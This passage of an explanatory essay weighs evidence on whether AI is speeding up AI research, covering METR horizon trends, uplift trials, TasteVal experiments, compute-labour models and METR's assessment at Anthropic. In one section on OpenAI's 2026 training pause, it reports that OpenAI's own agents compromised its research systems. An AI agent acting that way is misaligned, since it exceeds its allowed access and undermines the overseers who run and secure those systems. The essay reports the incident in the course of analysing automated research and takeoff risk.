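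Feedback could explain the whole gain only if AI had made progress three times as fast. Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Todd doubts this and cites an estimate of about 1.6 times, which would make total progress only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs compute. A larger training run looked like a more likely explanation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Chance was also plausible, because Anthropic had been behind its rivals and might have caught up. Outside estimates supported this by putting Mythos roughly on the industry-wide trend, even though it could look like an acceleration in Anthropic's own record.

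Later evidence is more favourable to feedback. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI may be roughly doubling the pace of progress there. But that estimate rests on information from inside the company, and the public horizon trend wouldn't establish it.

Todd's explanation is that general skills carry over to longer tasks. An AI that learns to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them might go from week-long tasks to month-long ones with little extra training. Its horizon would then grow at an accelerating rate even if people did all the research. A commenter on Todd's post objected that junior programmers who can finish a multi-week feature don't automatically know how to lead a multi-year project. If the commenter is right, longer tasks keep requiring new skills and this source of acceleration is weaker.

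### What a horizon measures

Ord compares a time horizon to the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before it breaks. The comparison shows how a horizon can grow without limit even if the AI only becomes more reliable at one kind of work.

Suppose a task consists of one-minute steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that fails on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 of them, so its horizon is 69 minutes. At a failure rate of 0.5% the horizon is 138 minutes, and at 0.1% it is 693 minutes. The horizon has grown tenfold while reliability per step has risen only from 99% to 99.9%. With no mistakes the horizon would be infinite, though the AI might still be able to do only the steps it started with.

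Now suppose that researchers reduce the failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point every month, starting from 1%. The horizon first doubles after 5 months, then after another 2.5, then another 1.25, and becomes infinite in month ten. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Christiano's picture of AI speeding up AI research. But people could produce this pattern with no help from AI, by making the same modest improvement every month.

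Success falls off more gently with task length than it would if each step had the same chance of ruining the task. Under that simple model, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but Todd puts the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at one hour, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. The decline is presumably gentler because some long tasks are easy and AI can correct some mistakes. An accelerating horizon still isn't enough to show that the research process is accelerating.

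The choice of scale creates a similar problem. A horizon that doubles every four months grows exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when measured in doublings. Epoch's index has no natural unit, and it can rise linearly while the corresponding horizon in hours grows exponentially. To say which scale matters for takeoff, we would need to know how much more research an AI can do when its score rises by a point or its horizon doubles. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate this, and their figure is about 9% more research productivity per index point.

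Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. If horizons double every four months, those tasks lag by about two years. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, and a lag would matter little if every skill improved at the same rate, but it would matter a lot if some skill that AI research needs improved more slowly.

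*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. For September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times smaller, and Google's was about 9 minutes. Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. The comparison has weaknesses, because METR never measured the 26.7-hour figure and real work can include tasks that nobody could complete. These weaknesses could more easily explain a lower starting point than slower growth, so forecasts of AI research automation that use METR's doubling time should account for the slower growth on real research.

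### How many more doublings?

A feedback loop should eventually be distinguishable from a one-time gain because it keeps shortening the doubling time as AI does more of the research. After a one-time gain, the doubling time drops to a new level and then stays there or lengthens. With feedback, the shortening should also appear in skills that companies don't specifically train, and it should exceed what growth in chips and staff can explain.

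Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect doubling times to shrink, so seeing them shrink would mainly count against people who expect no takeoff. The existing data can't show whether they have started shrinking. METR found that an exponential fit horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the newer task data and found that all four fit equally well. With a steady doubling time, AI would reach a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. With shrinking doubling times, it would do so between July 2028 and March 2032. Because these ranges overlap, even the date when AI reaches that horizon might not show which curve was right.

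To estimate how long it might take to tell steady growth from accelerating growth, suppose that the horizon is now 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. On the steady curve, every later doubling also takes four months, while on the accelerating curve, each takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so the accelerating horizon must be at least four times the steady one for the error bars around the two predictions not to overlap.

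If each doubling takes 10% less time, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Eight doublings take about 23 months, in which the steady curve manages 5.7. The gap is then 2.3 doublings, or about fivefold. After seven doublings it is still below fourfold. The same calculation for other rates, counting a working year as 2,000 hours, gives:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Doublings needed on the accelerating curve | Time | Horizon by then |
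|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 34 months | 16 working years |
| 10% | 8 | 23 months | 2 working years |
| 20% | 6 | 15 months | 6 working months |
| 50% | 4 | 7.5 months | 6 working weeks |

The longest task in METR's suite for Mythos takes a person about 30 hours. To detect all but the most extreme acceleration, METR would need many tasks that take people months or years, and it would struggle to pay several experts to attempt each one. The error bars for Mythos are also wider than a factor of two, running from 8.5 to 55 hours. With intervals that wide around both predictions, it would take nine doublings to tell them apart in the 10% case.

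Looking at many systems together would help, because some of their errors cancel out and METR's comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than its estimates of each system's horizon. But the calculation is too generous in one respect, because it assumes we know today's doubling time exactly. Over 23 months, a steady doubling time of 158 days gives 4.4 doublings and one of 104 days gives 6.7. The range Metavert reports for the present trend is therefore about as large as the gap an observer would be trying to detect.

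## Controlled experiments on AI and research work

The steepening trend in AI's abilities has several possible causes, and it is impossible to tell them apart from the trend alone. Experiments can better isolate AI's effect. If researchers randomly assign which tasks people do with AI, a systematic difference in speed between those tasks and the rest should come from the AI. Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning how much faster people finish the same work with AI. In other experiments, researchers give AI its own research problem and compare its results with those of human experts.

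### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) says the developers thought AI was speeding them up, which was wrong by at least 19 percentage points if the central estimate is right.

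AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The misjudgement still matters because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and participants in this trial reported that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than these estimates.

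METR's experiment had a selection problem because taking part meant risking having to work without AI, and some developers refused. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

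A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and two 20-hour tasks that AI shortens to 2 hours each. AI reduces the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of almost half. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial finds a saving of only 5%. METR points out that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the bias could still be large if the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most.

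The developers had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up. In the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

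Trials of this kind get harder to run as AI gets better, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it. Developers who run several AI agents at once also struggle to report how long each task took. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everybody the same fixed tasks. These changes might make it possible to measure coding speed reliably, but they wouldn't show whether the code was any good.

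### Work that passes the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, without knowing who had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, and METR's estimate for the AI changes allows for this inconsistency.

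The AI had one attempt and could not respond to comments, so maintainers might have accepted many of the rejected changes after a round of feedback. The newest system in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now over a year old. For takeoff, it matters more whether the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean automatic tests overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. But the difference is no longer statistically significant if METR counts only the best system at each date.

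### AI in charge of the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments and learns from them. The AI under test reads a research problem, describes an experiment, studies the result and decides what to try next. A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes all the code, so differences in coding skill shouldn't affect the comparison. Each run can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip. The eight problems are open-ended and cover areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding AI, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

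An AI counts as twice as efficient as an expert if it needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result that takes the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of their cost. The best efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

Efficiency appears to have accelerated sharply, but the quality of the final answers has not. The best AI's score at the end of a run has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends may reflect the same improvement. Suppose the second half of an expert's run raises the score by only 10%. An AI that scores 10% higher at every stage then matches the expert's final result in half the time, and so counts as twice as efficient. Once progress on a problem has flattened out, a small gain in quality therefore saves a lot of chip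 time. The efficiency trend is a better guide to takeoff if AI research mostly needs achievable results sooner, and the trend in final scores is better if it needs results that people can't reach at all.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the final answers for originality. Most tuned or combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' answers did either, so the result doesn't clearly support the gradual view. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

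A bigger limitation is that every problem came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, so that the AI had to devise its own measure of success, its efficiency fell by roughly half, though with only four problems that could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so the test doesn't show whether AI can pick a question worth asking. On that question, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE* that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time about which of two AI safety proposals was better. Human researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. AI can still do good safety research once somebody has set the problem. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI, working autonomously, produced better solutions than human experts.

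AI does worse on broader jobs. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agents had ten hours on one H100 for each combination of four small models and seven benchmarks. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the models their developers released. The raw models scored 7.5%, but showing them a few worked examples raised that to 18.1%. About two-thirds of the best agent's apparent gain was therefore available without any training.

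Agents still beat the official versions at some single skills. One agent raised a model's score for calling software functions to 89%, compared with 67% for the official version. The comparison is unfair in both directions, since developers use thousands of chip-hours for post-training but want a model that is good at everything. Newer agents have probably narrowed the gap with the official versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% with one of the four models, whose official version scored 44.8%.

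How AI compares with people also depends on how long the work continues. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. It estimated that each further 1% of speed costs very roughly $2,500 of human work, then looked for the budget above which people give better value than AI agents. The highest such budget was about $3,000, enough to buy a little over 1% of extra speed from people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* puts the total human effort at about $250,000 and notes that METR didn't test the newest models.

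Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, a company that runs it a hundred times won't get a hundred times the gain. METR attributes this to agents finding only certain kinds of improvement and soon running out of them. More copies of the same agent then add little, which would hinder any takeoff that depends on huge numbers of AI researchers. But this limit may be easing. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their answer after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

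### From a faster task to faster progress

Even a large and well-measured uplift on one task can speed up research only slightly. If AI halves the time that researchers spend on coding, and coding is 40% of their work, they get through their work 1.25 times as fast. But research also needs experiments, and labour has a weight of only a third in Ho and Whitfill's simple formula, so total research input rises by about 8%. The increase is smaller if people have to fix the AI's code, or if they use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

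Estimates of uplift based on the amount of code face the same difficulty. Kwa (2026) grants that eight times as much code at Anthropic doesn't mean eight times as much research, but argues that standard economic models still imply that each researcher's output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree.

Under the same formula, better experiments raise research input much more than faster coding does. If every experiment at a company gave 2.3 times as much useful information per hour of chip time, total research input would rise by about 74%, because compute has a weight of two-thirds. Uplift trials have so far measured coding, which probably matters less for takeoff than better experiments do.

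Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which had left it out. On TasteVal, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes experiments about 15% more efficient. At that rate, the feedback loop would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI directed all the research and no money went to human researchers. If people still received a third of the research budget, the loop could sustain itself only if experiments took no more than about 30% of the budget. Ho and Whitfill put compute at 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. A company that divided its money this way would probably still fall short of a self-sustaining loop, even if TasteVal's recent trend applied to all its experiments.

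The calculation gives fast-takeoff supporters a measured ability, which they had lacked, that could make the loop strong enough after full automation. But it assumes that eight small problems on one chip are a good guide to frontier research, which may well be false.

### Where human trials stop

Longer randomised trials with larger teams would improve these measurements, but they wouldn't measure what happens after automation. By Amdahl's law, the work people still do limits the size of the effect a trial can find, so both views of takeoff predict similar results until AI does most of the work.

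During a controlled trial, the AI either stays the same or improves for reasons unrelated to the trial. The trial can estimate how much today's AI helps to build the next system, but takeoff depends on whether that system then helps more, and sooner, to build its successor. To measure that directly, researchers would have to let the improved AI take over the research and repeat the process several times, at which point the experiment would itself be a small takeoff.

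Comparisons with human results also stop being useful once AI passes them. If an AI reaches the expert's best score on a TasteVal problem after ten hours, whatever it discovers in the next thirty does not change its efficiency relative to the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn partly avoid this by comparing new models with older ones. Tests in which all the researchers are AIs can continue past the human level in this way, as could Trammell's proposed experiment with ever larger groups of agents.

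### Changing the compute, or changing the researchers

Ho and Whitfill want experiments on the quantities that determine whether a software feedback loop can run on a fixed stock of chips. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each achieves. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data. A complementary experiment would keep the chips fixed and vary the number of researchers.

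| Experiment | Result favouring a fast takeoff | Result favouring a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Same researchers, random compute budgets | Researchers with little compute find almost as many improvements. AI could keep improving software without new chips. | Improvements rise almost in proportion to compute. The software loop stalls until companies get more chips. |
| Same compute, more researchers | Each increase in staff keeps adding improvements. | Extra staff soon add almost nothing. Millions of AI researchers would be mostly idle. |
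| Small methods retested at large scale | Small tests reliably pick the best methods for large models. | Only tests near full size are reliable, so chips limit the number of useful experiments. |
| Old and new training data swapped | Most progress comes from algorithms. | Most progress comes from data, and AI can't produce or select better data itself. |

The results in the middle column would remove obstacles to a fast takeoff but wouldn't establish one, because Christiano's gradual view also allows a strong software loop. The results in the right-hand column would be stronger evidence against one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers with little compute have a 90% chance of doing well if the fast view is right and a 60% chance if the gradual view is right. If they did well, Christiano's one-in-three estimate for a fast takeoff would rise to 43%, and if they did badly, it would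 fall to 11%.

An experiment with only two staff sizes wouldn't be enough, because the first increase in staff can help a lot even when compute is a tight bottleneck. If labour and compute have equal weights and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, every tenfold increase in researchers on fixed chips multiplies research input by 3.2. If σ is 0.5, the first tenfold increase multiplies it by 1.8 and the second by only 1.09. An informative experiment would therefore need to test every combination of several staff sizes and several compute budgets.

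Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigns compute to human researchers. Such a trial would be expensive, and it would detect only large effects because people and problems vary. Even with six runs per problem, the top of the interval for Opus 5.5 on TasteVal is almost four times the bottom. Ho and Whitfill add that only a few companies could test new methods at the scale of a frontier model. A commenter on their article doubts that such experiments are the right approach and would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data.

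Researchers have run parts of the programme. Gundlach and colleagues tested older language models in a way that is close to the scaling experiment. Their results support the gradual view because the largest gains depended on scale. Patel and Han ran the data experiment and found that data mattered more than model design. Both studies used only small models.

Another part of TasteVal comes closest to varying labour at fixed compute. Jaffe and Sherburn varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 thought about its experiments while keeping the same limit on chip time. Its efficiency rose with the amount of thinking. In the most demanding version, the AI had to keep thinking while each experiment ran, and it was 1.38 times as efficient as at its ordinary maximum. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. If the gain is real, extra AI labour can replace some compute, which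 strengthens the case for a fast takeoff. But having one researcher think more isn't the same as adding researchers, and the experiment added far less labour than full automation would.

An AI that could predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run it, so better prediction would weaken the compute bottleneck further. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the models' accuracy with that of a crude guess, that the next score would equal the last one, and with the estimated limit that random variation places on accuracy. The best model had closed about half the gap between the two. At the present rate of improvement, AI would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

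Using AI agents as the researchers would make the full set of combinations much easier to test. An Opus 5.5 run on TasteVal costs $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, so a company could run a small experiment about 32 times with AI for the cost of running it once with a human. AI agents are also more similar than people to the workforce that would exist after full automation. But the result would apply only to the agents tested. Newer models reach the same results on TasteVal with less compute, so the exchange rate between labour and compute is changing, and a measurement made with this year's AI could be out of date by the time AI does all the research.

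## What has been observed inside the companies

AI at the leading companies already helps to build its successors. Unlike any trial, the companies' records therefore cover frontier research at full scale, with AI that keeps improving as the work goes on. But AI's effect is hard to isolate in these records, because nobody assigns the AI at random and the companies' staff, chips and AI agents all increase at the same time. Most of the companies' own figures measure how much work AI does. In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, METR also estimated how much faster the models improve with AI's help, which matters more for takeoff.

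### What AI does at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until June 2026, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours in total than their AI agents ran. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. But an agent-workday only measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a good idea.

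The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though the count goes back only to January 2025. OpenAI points out that its compute grew a lot over the same period, and more chips would allow more experiments even without agents. Better evidence that agents save time comes from the company's help desks. Fewer researchers now come to the office hours that teams set up to help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

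People still direct the research. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. Agents succeeded at a growing share of the tasks researchers gave them over the year, but someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line correction or a new plan, so it's hard to tell from this figure how close the agents are to working alone.

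Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI's share of new code began to rise with the launch of the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025 and was over 80% by May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues' figure of 26% for work that AI does with only general human supervision is a better guide to automation, because it covers research and development as a whole. The gap between 80% and 26% also shows that much of the job remains after AI writes the code.

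In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median reported productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview was fourfold. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at the company for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Estimates of time saved can also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but AI saved that time only if Anthropic would otherwise have had someone do the work.

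AI performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a harder test, agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's results and those of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

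Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with what the human had done. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the staff. The rise of 13 points in five months is more informative, though the test covered only decisions within projects that people had already chosen.

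### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the analysis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

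Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its main analysis, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

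The uncertainty is wider than that interval, which allows only for errors in the models' scores. METR also had to assume how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks, and other assumptions gave factors from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate depends on this assumption because the index has no natural unit, and stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

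When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested this was either because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The choice of baseline affects the factor of 1.9 in both directions. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes nearly all of the industry's earlier speed-up, which Epoch AI dated to April 2024. The factor of 1.9 is therefore in addition to whatever reasoning models added. But Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which makes any later improvement look larger.

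Unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private risk report of August. Both figures come from the same company's data, so their agreement is only modest support.

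In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times its old rate, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, therefore take METR's figures to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

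Training compute was the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. METR had the company's compute figures and is confident that faster growth was not the cause.

The effect of staffing is harder to isolate. METR had headcount data, but interviewees gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. The 80% is a subjective estimate rather than the result of a formula with separate terms for AI, people and chips, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

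METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the effect by October 2026. Even then, AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" there, but METR's estimate is mostly about people doing research with AI's help.

Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers at Anthropic get more compute for experiments. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive and Anthropic triples its research compute to keep up. Under Tadepalli's formula, 55% of the gain, counted in doublings, then comes from labour and 45% from chips. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

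AI's share depends on whether Anthropic could get that many chips. If research compute had grown by a factor of only 1.7 beyond its usual growth, instead of 3, AI's share would be about 57%. Anthropic's records could presumably settle this, but METR's public conclusions don't settle it.

For the past year, AI could fairly get credit for both parts if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test. But a software feedback loop has to run on the chips a company already has, so only the 44% would be relevant to it. On a fixed stock of chips, AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, not 1.7.

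### Where OpenAI's chips went during the pause

OpenAI had to stop some of its training in the summer of 2026, which gives a rare view of how a company uses its compute when it can't train as planned. On 20 July, after finding that its own agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For about two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while some other research continued. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply, and until 6 August most of what the new model Astra still received went to testing the new safeguards.

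OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, confining work on Astra to more secure systems when early evidence suggested that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. Over the next week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

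OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments worth running as soon as chips became available. This fits the view that compute is scarce in AI research and researchers have more ideas than they can test. It also suggests that pausing one model may not slow AI progress.

But it doesn't show how much slower research goes with fewer chips, because the total hardly changed in August. The larger drop in July is closer to the experiment Ho and Whitfill want, in which the same researchers work with less compute. It would still be hard to interpret, because the researchers spent part of those weeks rebuilding their workflows, and OpenAI gives no estimate of the progress it lost.

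### From faster people to faster progress

When Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave very different estimates of how much AI progress speeds up if AI makes a company's researchers four times as fast. Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about four times in its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It added that doubling overall progress would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which suggests a gain of about 40 times.

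In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argues that about five times would be enough. The calculation uses the labour and compute formula that Tadepalli later borrowed, and assumes that better algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest. If labour speeds up and compute keeps to its usual growth,

total progress = ⅔ × (labour speed)^0.55 + ⅓

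With labour at 4 times its normal speed, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast and total progress is about 1.75 times as fast. To double total progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires labour at 5.3 times its normal speed. In a similar model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doubling total progress requires labour at about 8 times its normal speed.

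Nearly everything depends on the exponent, which measures how much labour matters compared with compute. Greenblatt thinks that anything from 0.3 to 0.7 is somewhat plausible. The same formula with other exponents gives:

| Exponent on labour | Progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Progress if labour is 12 times as fast | Labour speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 4.1 times | 3.7 times |
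| 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 39 |

Anthropic's figure of about 40 therefore requires an exponent of about a quarter, a little below Greenblatt's range. That exponent isn't absurd, since the one in Ho and Whitfill's simple formula is a third. The disagreement is largely the old one about whether compute is a bottleneck.

The disagreement may also be about what "uplift" means. Greenblatt uses the word to mean that everybody does everything faster, including meetings, reading and thinking. This is worth much more than hiring the same multiple of staff, who would have to divide the work and coordinate. It is also worth more than the same speed-up on this week's tasks, because those include tasks that people would have skipped without AI. The best guess for Mythos in this sense was about 1.55 times, compared with 4 in the staff poll. If the poll exaggerated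 that much, 40 on the poll might correspond to a far smaller real speed-up, and the two sides might disagree less than they appear to. Greenblatt allows for this reading and complains that Anthropic never said which meaning it intended.

METR's assessment offers a partial check on Anthropic's conversion. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR estimated that overall progress was by then about twice its old rate, whereas Anthropic's conversion would have required a reported speedup of about 40 times for progress to double. Brinsa notes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, that they may not be comparable with the March survey, and that AI was not the only cause of the doubling. Even so, Anthropic's original conversion now looks too reassuring.

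Greenblatt's answer holds up better, though METR's estimate doesn't confirm it. With an exponent of 0.55, AI must make labour 3.7 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast, so the polls' figures would be about three times too high. With an exponent of a third, labour must be 8.6 times as fast, which is much closer to what the staff reported. Both exponents fit METR's number, but they have different implications for takeoff. If labour then sped up by another factor of ten, total progress would reach 5.2 times the old rate with the first exponent and only 3.3 times with the second. Both calculations involve labour speedups of more than 30 times, beyond which Greenblatt no longer trusts the formula.

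Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to a larger number. She reasons that if total progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast, allowing for some uncertainty about AI's share. She treats labour and experiments as equally important, so she squares that figure to get a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

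Cotra then adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labour just to keep progress at its new rate. The simple formula leaves this out. After several months at that rate, researchers might have to work about 10 times as fast, which Cotra says agrees surprisingly well with the polls. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because she calls her own figure very uncertain and METR discounts the one from the polls. But her point about easy ideas is sound, and it means that AI's contribution can be growing even while the acceleration factor stays constant.

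Hiring is also unlikely to explain most of the acceleration under any of these conversions. To reach 1.9 with an exponent of 0.55, Anthropic would have needed the equivalent of its whole research staff working almost five times as fast. Doing so by hiring would have taken more than five times the usual staff, which METR would surely have seen in the headcount data.

If AI saved time only on the 26% of work that it does under general supervision, then by Amdahl's law labour could be at most 1.35 times as fast. A 3.7-fold gain means that AI must also be saving a great deal of time on work that people supervise closely.

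### What a factor near two can show

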